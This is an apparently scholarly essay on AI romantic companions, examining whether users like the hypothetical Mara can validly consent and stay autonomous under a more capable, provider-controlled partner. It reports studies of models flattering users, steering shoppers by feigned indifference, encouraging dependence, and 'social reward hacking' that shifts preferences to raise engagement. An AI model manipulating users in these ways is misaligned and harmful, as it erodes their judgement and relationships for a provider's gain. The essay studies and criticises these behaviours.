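Skill alone does not turn persuasion into manipulation. If a companion tells Mara the truth, keeps to what is relevant, doesn't conceal whom it serves, and would argue just as well for the other side if the facts supported it, it doesn't wrong her even if it persuades her every time. Skill could even make persuasion fairer, because a companion that understands her well can explain a point in terms she cares about and notice when she is too tired to decide.

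The persuader's skill matters directly only if manipulation is defined as hidden influence. The better a companion can predict Mara, the harder it is for her to see why it chose a particular remark. That remark might be manipulative from the companion even if it would be fair from a friend whose motives she can guess. This definition seems too strict if the companion has no ulterior motive, but Mara's difficulty in seeing its reasons is a good reason for suspicion.

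A persuader should also have less leeway the more skilled they are than the other person. We tolerate some flattery and exaggeration in shops and in courtship, partly because the other person can usually see through it and answer in kind. That tolerance depends on the two being roughly equal. A father wrestling with his brother or his small son must avoid hurting either, but he has to hold back far more with his son. Similarly, a companion with a large advantage over its user must meet the same standard as an equal, but some charm that would be harmless between equals violates it.

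More capable systems may also violate it more often. Yue and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulative tactics across 1,000 simulated conversations. Four models averaged more than 30 of a possible 150 points, and all four ranked in the top five for general ability. The other model in the top five, GPT-5.4, ranked second in ability but scored lower for manipulation, so ability evidently doesn't make manipulation inevitable. These results are only suggestive, because another language model both played the user and judged the conversations. Still, manipulation scores were higher for life plans, purchases and public affairs than for emotional support, so Mara may be at greater risk of manipulation when she asks about a job or a fund than when she asks for comfort.

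The tactics were mostly subtle. Flattery was among the most common, and in 13,000 conversations the judge never found a model flatly denying an established fact. Most shoppers in the book experiment did not notice when chatbots steered them by being unenthusiastic about the other books, and steering by a more skilled chatbot would presumably be even harder to detect.

Noggle remarks that we recognise manipulation best in close relationships, because recognising it requires knowing what the other person believes and wants. Mara is close to her companion but doesn't know what it believes or wants. She could still ask it to argue against the fund as hard as it argued in favour. A half-hearted answer would be a warning, since the shopping chatbots steered people in much the same way. A convincing answer would be more reassuring if she asked before making up her mind, because a companion that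 knows her well might be able to tell when a fair answer would no longer change her decision.

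## Consent between unequal partners

A persuader who never lies, flatters or threatens might still be so good at getting agreement that the agreement means very little. Pataranutaporn and Mahari come close to saying this when they credit AI with the collective charm of all human culture. The numbered steps below set out the argument from asymmetry.

1. Consent is valid only if it expresses the person's own will, free of controlling influence.
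2. A party with a large enough capability asymmetry in its favour can get her agreement whatever her will was.
3. If that party can do this and gains by it, her agreement is no sign of her will.
4. So her consent to that party is void, or at least nobody can rely on it.

Mara's renewal of her subscription is the best test of the argument, because it gives the provider permission.

### Influence and control

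Influence alone can't void consent, or courtship would leave hardly any valid marriages. Premise 1 is plausible only if "controlling influence" means something narrower.

Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, explain control with the case of Yadira, who wants fifty dollars from Dashawn. She could threaten to post intimate pictures of him online. Or, knowing that he worries about refugees, she could say she is collecting for refugee children and then keep the money. In their view, the lie controls his decision as much as the threat does, and his consent is void either way. In both versions, Yadira uses a method she has no right to use, and it works. A threat to stroke his hair would have been too weak to control him.

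Now suppose that Yadira really is collecting for refugees, and describes their situation so well that Dashawn gives her the money. She has every right to persuade him this way, and his consent is valid, so greater persuasive skill is not the same as control. This case defeats the argument unless a persuader is so effective that the other person's reasons stop mattering. If a companion could get Mara to agree to anything, her agreement would depend on the companion's goals and not on her, even if everything it told her that evening was true. The argument therefore needs premise 2 to be literally true.

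No experiment has found that a more persuasive AI eliminates people's ability to resist it. Slightly more than half of the people who opposed a policy still opposed it after the AI that out-argued champion debaters tried to persuade them. A long attachment might weaken such resistance, but nobody has shown that attachment eliminates it.

### How much an agreement shows

Premise 3 is worrying even without full control, because agreement becomes a poorer guide to what people wanted as a persuader succeeds more often. Suppose that a share *w* of people would agree without any persuasion, and that the persuader wins over a share *k* of the others and puts nobody off. The chance that a person who agreed would have done so anyway is then

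*w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*) × *k*).

If *k* is 0, the chance is 100%. If *k* is 1, everyone agrees and the chance is *w*, so we learn nothing from someone's agreement. Premise 3 is strictly true only in that case. For the shoppers who picked a sponsored book, the chance is 44%, since the chatbot's persuasion caused the other 56% of those choices. Before anyone knew what a shopper had picked, the chance would have been 27%, so her choice is some evidence of what she wanted, though weak. A refusal would be stronger evidence, since on these assumptions the only people who refused a sponsored book would have refused one anyway.

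The formula also counts honest persuasion as a reason for doubt. If Mara renews because her companion told her something true and relevant, the decision is still hers, even though she might not have renewed without that persuasion.

*k* stands for what a persuader does, not what it could do. A barrister may be able to talk her husband into moving to Leeds even if she has never tried. If he says he'd like to live there, we should normally believe him. Premise 3 allows for this only in the words "gains by it", since people who profit from a power are more likely to use it. The barrister's gain is a weak reason for suspicion, because she has to live with her husband afterwards. A company with a million subscribers can measure which messages lead to renewals and has an obvious reason to send more of them. The premise is therefore much more convincing about Mara's renewal, which pays the provider,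 than about the job she turned down.

### Void, exploited or impossible to tell

The argument's conclusion is compatible with three different verdicts on the renewal. One is that Mara's consent was void, in which case the provider never had permission to charge her and owes her a refund, even if she enjoyed every evening.

A person may consent to a relationship and still be exploited. *Exploited Consent* (Archard, 1994) discusses people who agree to sex because of the other person's position. In one passage, quoted in Lewis's *Can a Student "Consent" to a Sexual Relationship with a Professor?*, a pupil or patient sleeps with a man "because he is her teacher or therapist" and would be most unlikely to do so otherwise. An AI companion's patience and wit are more like a lover's attractive qualities than like a position, and people don't generally consider it exploitative to be loved for one's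 wit. But some people turn to an AI for counselling after a death and end up in a paid romance with it. Archard's description fits them well because they came to trust the AI as a counsellor.

People can be exploited even when their consent is valid. Zwolinski (2018), in *Exploitation and Consent*, defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone's vulnerability, and argues that people can validly consent to it. Joel Feinberg, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, likewise held that someone can be a victim of exploitation despite "fully voluntary consent". A driver who charges a stranded family ten times the usual fare exploits them, even though they know exactly what they are agreeing to. An AI partner's provider that raised its price for its loneliest users would be doing much the same.

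*Exploitation's Grounding Problem* raises a puzzle here. If the family is better off with the lift and validly consents to the fare, the unfairness of the price can't by itself explain why the driver wrongs them. Something else must explain the wrong, such as a duty he has neglected.

The remaining verdict is that nobody, including Mara, can tell whether her consent is valid. That uncertainty doesn't make it void, just as a will may be genuine even after all its witnesses have died. Some people also have more evidence than others. Mara's sister sees only that Mara seems content, and has good reason to take her at her word. The provider has the conversations, the companion's instructions and perhaps the results of tests on what makes people renew. If those tests show that pleading works and the companion pleaded, the provider can't treat Mara's renewal as proof that she wanted to stay. Courts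 sometimes use the presumption of undue influence to make the stronger party produce the evidence in such cases.

### Teachers and students

Most universities that restrict affairs between professors and students rely on something like the argument from asymmetry. According to Srinivasan's *Sex as a Pedagogical Failure* (2020), an estimated 17% of American universities had a policy on such relationships in 1989. A 2014 survey found that 84% did, and that 98% justified their restrictions by the difference in power. Srinivasan leaves open how far the rules should go, but she thinks this justification is mistaken.

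It does fit some cases. Mechelle Vinson, a bank teller, had sex with her branch manager over four years under persistent pressure. In 1986, the US Supreme Court held in her case that an employee may go along with sex "voluntarily" and still be a victim of harassment, because the test is whether she welcomed the advances. A student who fears for her grades may be in a similar position. But a student who finds her professor attractive and pursues him isn't afraid of him. Insisting that she can't consent treats a grown woman as incapable, and Srinivasan compares it to turning the rapist's "no means yes" into "yes means no".

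Her own objection to the professor is that he was supposed to be teaching. He knows things his student wants to know, and by taking her on he implicitly promises to narrow the gap in knowledge between them. If he turns her eagerness to learn into desire for him, he fails her as a teacher, however enthusiastic she is. Neglecting a duty like this could explain how someone wrongs a person who consents.

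Students often feel betrayed afterwards. Srinivasan cites a survey of 464 women psychologists, 17% of whom had had sex with their professors as graduate students. Those who had been in such relationships judged them far more harshly in retrospect. Their regret makes sense if a teacher had betrayed their trust, and it doesn't show that they failed to consent at the time. *Problematising consent* (2025), which examines women's accounts of relationships with faculty, warns that talk about consent can lead people to dismiss or distort what these women say. A woman who said yes can't explain what was wrong if the only question is whether she consented.

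Mara's companion doesn't mark her work, and no classmate loses out because it favours her. But Srinivasan's main objection still applies to an AI that promises to improve its user. If it promises to make a shy man more confident with people, it breaks that promise if he avoids them because of it. The objection doesn't apply to a companion sold purely as a romance, which makes no such promise.

### Therapists and patients

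The rules for therapists are stricter. Courtois, in *Revisiting the Topic of Sexual Boundary Violations by Psychotherapists*, states that the therapist's advantage in power, status and knowledge leaves patients unable to consent. *Sex Between Therapists and Clients* pools national studies and estimates that about 4.4% of therapists have nonetheless had sex with clients (7% of the men and 1.5% of the women).

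The traditional explanation is transference, Freud's term for a patient's tendency to direct at the analyst feelings she first had for her parents or other important figures in her childhood. Freud warned analysts not to credit their own charms when a patient fell in love with them. But he also thought that all love involves such projection, as Srinivasan points out, so transference can't show that a patient's love is unreal. *Psychiatrist-Patient Boundary Issues Following Treatment Termination* adds that many psychiatrists deny the concept's validity or don't use it, and that it often applies outside therapy too. Freud himself defended the ban on more practical grounds. He argued that an affair with the analyst wrecks the treatment, whose purpose is to free the patient from her neurosis.

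The rule on former patients also suggests that a therapist's knowledge of a patient isn't the only obstacle to consent. The Jung Page's *Lust, Love, and Countertransference* describes the American Psychological Association's 1992 code, which barred therapists from sex with former patients for two years and after that required them to show that they had not exploited the patient. Therapists still remember after two years what their patients told them, so if that knowledge alone made consent impossible, the bar would have to be permanent. Some professional bodies do make it permanent, but the American rule makes more sense as a precaution against dependence, which may fade.

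An AI companion resembles a therapist in that only the user really confides. Users can also bring to it feelings they have about someone else, like the woman who modelled her companion on a man who had rejected her. But most companions aren't providing treatment that a romance could undermine. The therapists' rule against romance with patients applies best when a provider offers a chatbot as help with anxiety or grief and then lets it become a lover, because the user might have to lose that relationship to finish recovering.

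### Gaps in age

English law sets the age of consent at 16 but raises it to 18 in some cases, such as when the older person works at the younger one's school. Gillespie and Ost point out in *The “Higher” Age of Consent and the concept of Sexual Exploitation* that no single age can measure capacity, because people mature at different speeds. Parliament settled on 16 in the nineteenth century, after newspaper stories about child prostitution, as a political compromise with no scientific basis. With a fixed age, everyone can know where the line is, and courts don't have to examine a teenager's maturity. When Parliament created the offence of abusing a position of trust in 2000, it likewise did not require proof that the adult had exploited the position. Gillespie and Ost support a higher age for exploitative relationships but would judge each one by its circumstances instead of relying on a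 fixed list.

A clear line has the same merit if the aim is to keep children away from romantic AI companions. The law draws no such line between human adults, so a woman of 25 may marry a man of 75 even if he is much more experienced.

Human rules transfer badly to adults with AI companions for two further reasons. First, most of the gaps between people close with time, as students graduate and 17-year-olds turn 18. Mara will not catch up with her companion, so a rule that made her wait until they were equals would be a lifetime ban. Second, the human rules restrict the weaker party fairly little. A student who can't date her professor can date almost anyone else, whereas a ban on companions would remove every partner of that kind.

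### Lies about deal-breakers

Deception is a stronger reason to doubt consent than asymmetry, because a lie can void consent even if the liar is no cleverer than the victim. Dougherty (2013) argues in *Sex, Lies, and Consent* that culpably deceiving someone into sex is seriously wrong whenever the lie hides a deal-breaker, a fact that would have made the person refuse, however trivial it seems to others. In his example, Victoria wants to sleep only with people who share her love of nature and peace. Chloe, who has served in the military and likes animals only to eat or to hunt, poses as an animal-loving humanitarian, and they spend the night together. Dougherty concludes that Victoria did not validly consent.

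Dougherty supports this with an example. Aisha asks a man if she can bring her dog into his flat, telling him it is a Great Dane, and he agrees. He comes home to find a Chihuahua, a breed she knows he loathes. She can hardly defend herself by saying that he agreed to admit her dog, because he agreed to admit a Great Dane. Dougherty reasons that if a lie can void permission to enter a flat, it can also void permission to touch someone's body, which matters much more.

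Most people are more lenient than this about lies in love, and so is the law. Wertheimer (2010), in *Deception*, describes the law's traditional principle as *caveat amator*, "let the lover beware", although people can usually cancel a commercial agreement if they were deceived. He isn't sure the difference makes sense, since a lie prevents the other person from judging whether sex suits her interests and values. But he is more permissive than Dougherty about how serious the wrong is. Dougherty reports that Wertheimer measures this largely by the distress an act is likely to cause. By that measure, a man who pretends to have a Harvard degree commits no grave offence, even if the woman would otherwise have refused to have sex with him. Dougherty replies that a man who has sex with a comatose patient, and makes sure that nobody will ever find out, causes no distress but still does something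 terrible.

Other critics also want to grade lies by seriousness. *Not What I Agreed To* observes that people naturally do this, with lies about one's identity or a condom at the top and lies about one's tastes at the bottom. *Consent and Deception* defends such distinctions and denies that deception necessarily undermines consent seriously. Neil Manson proposes that deception voids consent only when it concerns a strong deal-breaker, one that would still have decided the matter if the person's life had been somewhat different. Bromwich and Millum object that if a deceived woman were told the morning after that she would hardly have minded in a slightly different life, she could answer, "But you deceived me into sex in this world!"

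Mara's relationship falls on both sides of Wertheimer's contrast because it is both a romance and a subscription. The law tolerates lovers' lies partly because it is hard to establish afterwards what someone said and meant. A provider usually has a record of every message, and it is selling something, so it has a weak claim to the leniency we show to lovers. Any wrong to Mara is much smaller than the ones Dougherty has in mind because nobody touches her body, but his reasoning covers property as well as sex. If her companion falsely assures her that it has no instructions to keep her subscribed, and she would have cancelled had she known the truth, she did not validly consent to the charge.

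"I love you" is a harder case. According to Dougherty, Archard suggests in a later book that a false declaration of love need not void consent, because the deceived person's will is still sufficiently involved. Dougherty objects that it does void consent if she would have refused a partner who didn't love her. By this test, a companion's false "I love you" could void the consent of a user who pays because she believes it loves her, but not that of a user who would pay just as much for a companion that felt nothing.

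### What a companion would have to disclose

If every unknown deal-breaker voided consent, hardly anyone could be sure of having obtained it. Dougherty considers a case in which Candace stores antique skis in Courtney's basement. Neither knows that the skis belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney's consent is invalid, though he doesn't blame Candace. Bromwich and Millum think this shows that his theory is wrong. It would oblige two people on a successful first date to spend an hour going through possible deal-breakers before they had sex, and someone who later felt bad about the night might turn out never to have consented to it.

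Under their alternative, whether consent is valid depends on what the person asking for it knows. If she conceals a fact that she has reason to think would decide whether the other person agrees, the consent is void. Candace knew nothing about Stalin, so she did not control Courtney's decision, and Courtney's consent is valid.

On this test, a companion's user needs the facts that the provider knows and has reason to think would make her refuse, but not an explanation of how language models work. These facts probably include whether the companion has instructions to sell her things or discourage her from leaving, who else can read or use what she confides, and that the provider can change or end the companion. For many users, they also include whether the companion has the feelings it expresses. On that question, a provider can honestly say only that training and instructions produced the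 companion's words, and that those words are not reliable reports of feelings.

The companion may know none of this, since it can be as ignorant of its own training as Candace was of the skis. The provider cannot plead ignorance, so it must make the disclosure and must not instruct the companion to contradict the disclosure.

A provider's duty to disclose becomes more demanding when its companion models the user well. Dougherty allows that a man who will sleep only with people born under Pisces may have to say so himself, because nobody could be expected to guess. But after Mara has confided in her companion for fourteen months, it may have ample evidence that she would cancel if she learned that its sadness was scripted. The provider would then have less excuse for not telling her, even if she never said it mattered.

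Disclosure in a writing tool's terms of service comes too early for someone who falls in love with the tool a year later. Renewal is a better time, because the user is about to give permission again. The companion could drop its character, state the main facts in a few sentences and ask whether she wants to continue. If she understands those facts and does want to continue, the fiction wasn't hiding a deal-breaker among them, and the companion can resume it. Dougherty accepts that people sometimes want illusions in love, and thinks these don't threaten their consent if they would still agree once they knew the truth. But disclosure won't remove every influence. In the British experiment, a chatbot kept about half its persuasive effect even when people could read its instructions.

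### Whether doubting her consent demeans her

Suppose Mara learns all this and renews, and her sister still says that she can't really consent because the companion is too good at talking to her. Mara would be right to feel insulted. Her sister is saying, without pointing to a lie or a threat, that a woman of 44 can't decide how to spend her own evenings. Mara couldn't defend herself, because her sister could take anything Mara said as further proof of the companion's influence.

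Srinivasan mocks a similar attitude to students in a passage of her book that *pedagogy in the sheets* quotes. If students can't consent, she writes, they must be like children, or else the "dazzling force of the professor" must have incapacitated them, and "which professor is really that good?" The joke depends on professors being ordinary people. An AI companion could in principle have that much influence. But many people in the experiments so far have resisted AI influence, so it seems too weak to justify telling an adult that her consent doesn't count.

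Loneliness doesn't by itself make consent invalid. A patient with only one possible treatment can validly consent to it, and we would be appalled if her doctor withheld it because she was too desperate to give valid consent. Desperation makes people easier to exploit, which is a good reason to restrain those who sell to them. But if we declare a lonely man's consent void, he loses the relationship because of someone else's misconduct. Wrongly treating consent as invalid also does the most harm to people with no alternative, who may be left with nobody.

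Most disabled adults are as capable of consent as anyone else. A man who rarely goes out because of a spinal injury needs nobody's approval to have an AI girlfriend. Intellectual disability can raise a real question about capacity, and philosophers disagree about how to answer it. According to a review of Wertheimer's *Consent to Sexual Relations* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks the validity of consent to sex by women with such disabilities depends partly on whether men are taking advantage of them and whether the women will have the opportunity to experience intimacy and sexual pleasure. The reviewer objects that neither bears on whether a woman is able to decide.

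The objection seems right about what a particular woman can understand. But someone still has to decide how much understanding is enough, and Wertheimer's considerations apply to that decision. It has to weigh the risk of exposing people to abuse if the standard is too low against the risk of denying some of them intimacy for life if it is too high. The standard for an AI companion could reasonably be lower than for sex, since a companion can't make her pregnant, infect her or hit her. She would still need to understand that it is a program and that a company runs it and charges her for it.

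Rules that bind providers are much less open to the charge of paternalism. A law against fraud doesn't imply that customers are fools, and Dougherty notes that a con man does no less wrong when his victims half wanted to believe him. We can respect Mara's decision to renew and still condemn the provider for how it obtained her agreement. But such rules can still take something away from users, since some people may enjoy a jealous companion that begs them to stay, just as others enjoy frightening films. Banning the jealous character for everyone would treat these people as unable to tell a game from a threat. A rule could avoid this by letting users ask for the character, provided they know who profits from it.

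## Autonomy over time and under another's power

Suppose each of Mara's conversations with her companion was fair and she validly agreed to everything. After fourteen months, she could still find that she sees fewer friends, no longer looks at other jobs and wants to do little in the evenings except talk to the companion. No single conversation would have caused this. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that the harm in such relationships comes from the pattern of many exchanges, since the same kind words may console one person and entrap another. In one pattern they describe, decisions gradually pass from the user to the system.

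A person can change gradually without losing her autonomy, as long as she is still in charge of her life afterwards. Marriage, parenthood and religious conversion can all change what people want, and many people are glad of the change.

The standard for this can't be very high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes between the basic autonomy that lets most adults speak for themselves and an ideal of complete freedom from distorting influence, which perhaps nobody reaches. People can also lack autonomy in only one respect, as addicted smokers do. So even if one of Mara's wishes weren't her own, that wouldn't give anyone else the right to run her life.

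### Approving of one's own desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that a desire is a person's own if she wants it to be the one that moves her to act. When an addict who hates his craving gives in to it, he acts on a desire that is not his own in this sense. A violinist's longing to practise is her own if she is glad to have it. Mara wants to talk to her companion tonight, but if she wishes she would rather phone her sister, her desire to talk to it is not fully hers in this sense.

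A long-standing objection is that manipulation can produce someone's approval of a desire as well as the desire itself. A woman brought up to believe that wives should obey may sincerely approve of her own obedience. Asking whether she also approves of that approval raises the same doubt, and so does every further question of this kind.

With an AI companion, this becomes a practical problem because many people reflect by talking. If Mara wonders whether she spends too many evenings with her companion, she may well raise it with the companion. If it answers that she works hard and has earned her evenings, it has influenced both her desire and her approval of that desire. The endorsement test works best when she reflects away from the companion.

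Reflection can mislead in the opposite direction too. Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* gives the example of Thomas Hardy's Jude, who is married and in love with his cousin Sue. When Jude reflects, he persuades himself that he feels only friendly concern for her, but his jealousy and cold sweats are better evidence of what he wants. Mara might disapprove of her attachment mainly because her colleagues laugh at people with AI partners, in which case her disapproval would be a poor guide to her own values.

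### How the desire arose

Christman prefers a historical test. A person is not autonomous with respect to a desire or trait if learning how she acquired it would make her disavow it. He imagines a woman who is devoted to revolutionary activities only because someone kidnapped and tortured her, though she no longer remembers it. If remembering it would make her reject her devotion, the devotion isn't autonomous.

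A person fails the test only if she feels alienated from the desire itself, as if it were an outside force that she wanted to resist or be rid of. Disliking its history is not enough, since someone may think her parents were too strict and still accept the character she developed as a result. Christman adds that a person must be able to change what she rejects, and that nothing may distort her reflection so badly that its result is fixed in advance. Drugs, intimidation and an education that leaves no room for questions could all do this. The last condition is his answer to the objection about tainted approval.

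Mara turned down the job because she wanted to stay in her city. Perhaps her AI companion had asked what she would miss, and she noticed that she kept bringing up her sister. Learning that her wish had formed this way probably wouldn't make her disown it. Or perhaps the provider had found that customers who move for work tend to cancel, so it trained the companion to respond warmly when customers talked of staying and flatly when they talked of leaving.

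She would be furious to learn the second history, but she might still want to stay, because her sister does live nearby. By Christman's test the wish would then be hers, even though the provider had wronged her by encouraging it in this way. The wish would fail the test if it collapsed as soon as she learned that history.

Critics think the test is too easy to pass. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, argues that Christman leaves unclear how much alienation it takes to fail. If only deep alienation counts, the test misses everyone between wholehearted approval and revulsion. Mara might well be among them, uneasy about her evenings but not desperate to change them. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Christman's later book objects that imagined reflection is too weak a requirement. A woman who never thinks about her life could pass because she would approve of it if she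 did.

A companion's influence also becomes harder to test for as it spreads. Christman expects people to examine one trait at a time, which means judging it by their other values. If the companion influenced only Mara's wish to stay, she can judge that wish by values it didn't influence. If after ten years it has influenced most of what she cares about, she may find little to reject, so the most thorough influence could be the most likely to pass Christman's test. Parents influence their children just as thoroughly, but most children also have teachers, friends and books that disagree with their parents. Mara therefore has a strong reason to keep other people in her life, even if the companion gives excellent advice.

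Mara could also have set her own standard at the start. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that people have preferences about how their preferences change. On the first evening, before the companion could have influenced her answer, she might have said that she would be happy for it to make her keener on exercise, but not less keen on her sister. That answer shouldn't bind her for ever, since she may learn something that gives her good reason to see less of her sister, but a large departure from it would be worth discussing with someone else.

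### What people's approval afterwards can show

Researchers can prompt the reflection Christman imagines by telling people how an experiment influenced them and asking about their choice. In the book experiment, most people who had kept their book stood by that choice after the researchers revealed the sponsorship, so few of them seem to have felt alienated from it.

But they had learned only part of its history, because nobody told them which of the chatbot's remarks had swayed them. They were also judging the book partly by opinions they had got from the chatbot a few minutes earlier. Rejecting a choice would have been ambiguous too, because someone angry at the trick might give up a book she would have enjoyed.

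Asking Mara would be more informative if she could read the relevant conversations and the provider's instructions, spend some weeks away from the companion, and then talk to someone with no stake in her answer. This would show what she accepts now, but not what she would have wanted if she had never met the companion. Finding that out would require comparing her with similar people who hadn't met it.

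Such an inquiry can also damage a relationship. Christman describes a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her commitment to her partner. Even if she has decided she is more committed than ever, he may be shocked, and their bond may suffer. Mara could feel disloyal for examining her companion's influence. That would be a reason to do it gently, but it wouldn't justify letting the provider withhold the records from her.

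### Partners who build autonomy

These tests treat other people mainly as a threat to autonomy. Relational accounts start from the fact that we need other people to become autonomous. A child learns what she wants partly because adults ask her and take her answers seriously. An adult can lose the ability to tell what she wants if her husband ridicules every decision she makes. The philosopher Paul Benson argues that autonomy requires enough self-worth to trust one's own decisions. If Mara's companion helped her trust her own decisions, it would have made her more autonomous, even though she relied on the companion.

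Some philosophers hold that nobody who lives under another person's authority is autonomous, however freely she chose that life. The usual objection is that this makes autonomy depend on whether the philosopher approves of her way of life. A nun who has thought hard about her vows seems to govern her life better than many people who obey nobody.

A companion that builds autonomy may have to change what its user wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives several examples of accepted attempts to shape preferences, including public health measures against smoking and Aristotle's view that moral education should train desire. It also cites feminist scholars who argue that we can't take preferences formed under inequality at face value. A woman who has learned never to ask for anything may sincerely prefer not to ask for a pay rise. A companion that encouraged her to ask would be changing her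 preferences, probably for the better. The danger is that the provider would decide which preferences need correcting, and it might readily include a preference for spending less time online.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) recommends the Socratic tradition as a way to change people's views without reducing their autonomy. In a Socratic conversation, questions help a person find the weak points in her own position. If Mara asked about the job, a companion using this method would find out what she expected to regret, make the best case for the option she was leaning against, and suggest that she talk to someone who had lived in the other city. Months later it might ask how the decision had turned out, so she could learn when to trust her own judgement.

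Too many questions would be maddening to someone who wants sympathy after a bad day, and taking advice is compatible with autonomy. A better sign of Mara's autonomy than the number of questions would be whether she decides more confidently, and at least as well, on days when the companion isn't available.

Some users say their companions do help them in this way. Lee and colleagues interviewed 13 people, three of whom said the relationship had helped them develop, including one who had become more sociable with humans. Others regarded the first time their companion "called out" their behaviour as a milestone. Because the participants were so committed, we can't tell from these reports how common such benefits are.

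### When the relationship changes the goal

Engineers usually call an AI system aligned if it reliably does what people want or intend. They try to specify people's goals or learn them from examples, then correct the system using people's feedback. This works best if the goals exist beforehand and the system doesn't alter them. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a close relationship with the system undermines both steps, because it changes what the user wants and how she judges what she gets.

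Suppose Mara rates an evening with her companion at 6 out of 10 and an evening with friends at 7. The provider has trained the companion to increase the time she spends with it. The companion could become better company until she rates evenings with it at 8. It could also keep reminding her of every time her friends slighted her, until she rates evenings with them at 5. In both cases she would choose the companion and could truthfully say that she got what she preferred.

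The second method is an example of what Kirk and colleagues call "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more to clean up. In the social version, the system uses emotional and social cues to change a person's preferences or perceptions, which brings it longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of her long-term wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues think this may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because then there is no obvious attacker to guard against.

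They suggest that companions should sometimes introduce friction, for example by making it slightly harder to hand over a task the user wants to learn. They also want systems to help people notice patterns in the relationship that they would reject if they saw them, which is close to applying Christman's test during the relationship. But they concede that legitimate changes in preference are still hard to distinguish from undue influence. They draw on earlier research and don't measure how often companions change people in this way.

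### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper calls a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a test, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings.

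The table combines their results with the rates in Anthropic's summary. The ratings come from a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations in which users clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| What the conversation could distort | A severe case | How often severe | Users' ratings where the potential was moderate or severe | Users' ratings where there were signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
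| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion that people are plotting against him | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | A user trusts only Claude to tell her what is right | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of her life | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases were rare, but conversations about relationships and lifestyle were much riskier than average. About 8% of them had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% for software development. In one pattern, people asked Claude what to write to someone they were dating, and Claude gave them the exact words and emojis and told them how many hours to wait. Some who sent such messages regretted it and told Claude "it wasn't me".

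The users usually asked for verdicts and scripts willingly, and Claude supplied them. Anthropic concludes that people were mostly giving up their judgement voluntarily rather than under pressure from Claude. This makes the cases different from most manipulation, but they can still be harmful. If a friend asks you every day what to say to her husband, you can undermine her marriage just by always answering.

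The ratings give reason not to rely on approval. People liked the potentially disempowering conversations more than other conversations, and those who had apparently adopted false beliefs still liked them. A quick thumbs-up falls far short of the reflective approval Frankfurt had in mind, but companies can use such ratings in training. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing replies by its scores did not much change how common disempowering ones were.

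The more attached a user seemed to the AI, the more often the conversation had disempowering potential and the more often it showed signs that disempowerment had occurred. Attachment may not have caused this, because a personal crisis could lead someone both to become attached to an AI and to ask it to make decisions for them.

The study's greatest weakness for judging companions is that it examined conversations one at a time. Someone who has a conversation every night for fourteen months has about 425 of them. If each had an independent 1 in 1,300 chance of severe potential to distort her beliefs, the chance of at least one such conversation would be

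1 − (1 − 1/1,300)⁴²⁵ ≈ 28%.

The assumption of independence is certainly wrong. Severe conversations probably cluster among certain users, so most people's chance would be lower and a few people's much higher. The rates also come from a general assistant and mostly from practical conversations. Still, the calculation shows why an event that is rare in any one conversation may not be rare over a whole relationship. Sharma and colleagues suspect that small distortions also compound, because a person who acts on them ends up in circumstances that suit her less and less. They compare this to people who "lose themselves" in a human relationship and realise it only years later.

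### Power that nobody uses

Unused power may also threaten a person's autonomy. The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, where domination means being subject to another's unchecked power. One of his examples is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband indulges her in almost everything, but the law and custom of the time would let him forbid most of it. She can do as she likes only while he allows it, so she has to keep him happy.

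A provider can't give Mara orders, but it can alter or remove the partner she talks to every night. She can cancel, just as a tenant can leave a bad landlord, and this limits the provider's power, though less so the more attached she is. Some people in a study by Lee and colleagues had changed how they spoke to their companions to avoid triggering the provider's safety rules. This resembles Nora's caution, although people also watch their words on any moderated website.

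In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange accepts that the provider's control over a companion meets Pettit's conditions for domination. But he thinks the distinctive wrong is to encourage the expectations of a personal relationship while keeping a power that prevents anyone from meeting them. A provider could have the same control over ordinary software without encouraging anyone to love it.

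He argues that commitment, confiding and reconciliation make sense between two parties only under three conditions:

- **Independence:** what each party contributes comes from that party, not from an outsider's specifications.
- **Non-control:** no outsider can decide at will how either party behaves towards the other.
- **Non-substitutability:** no outsider can replace or remake one of them while the relationship appears to continue.

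Companions fail all three. The provider sets the limits on what a companion can improvise, can change those limits, and can replace the model while keeping the companion's name and memories. Users who write a companion's instructions must still work within those limits.

In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, released an update that stopped its companions from engaging in sexually explicit role-play. People came back to partners they had known for months or years and found them "cold" or "distant", and some said their partner had become a different person. Telling the companion how much this hurt was useless, because it hadn't made the decision and couldn't reverse it. Some users tried to rebuild trust with the altered companion, though Luka could have altered it again the next day. Luka could apologise to them as customers, but nobody in the relationship could apologise as the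 partner who had let them down.

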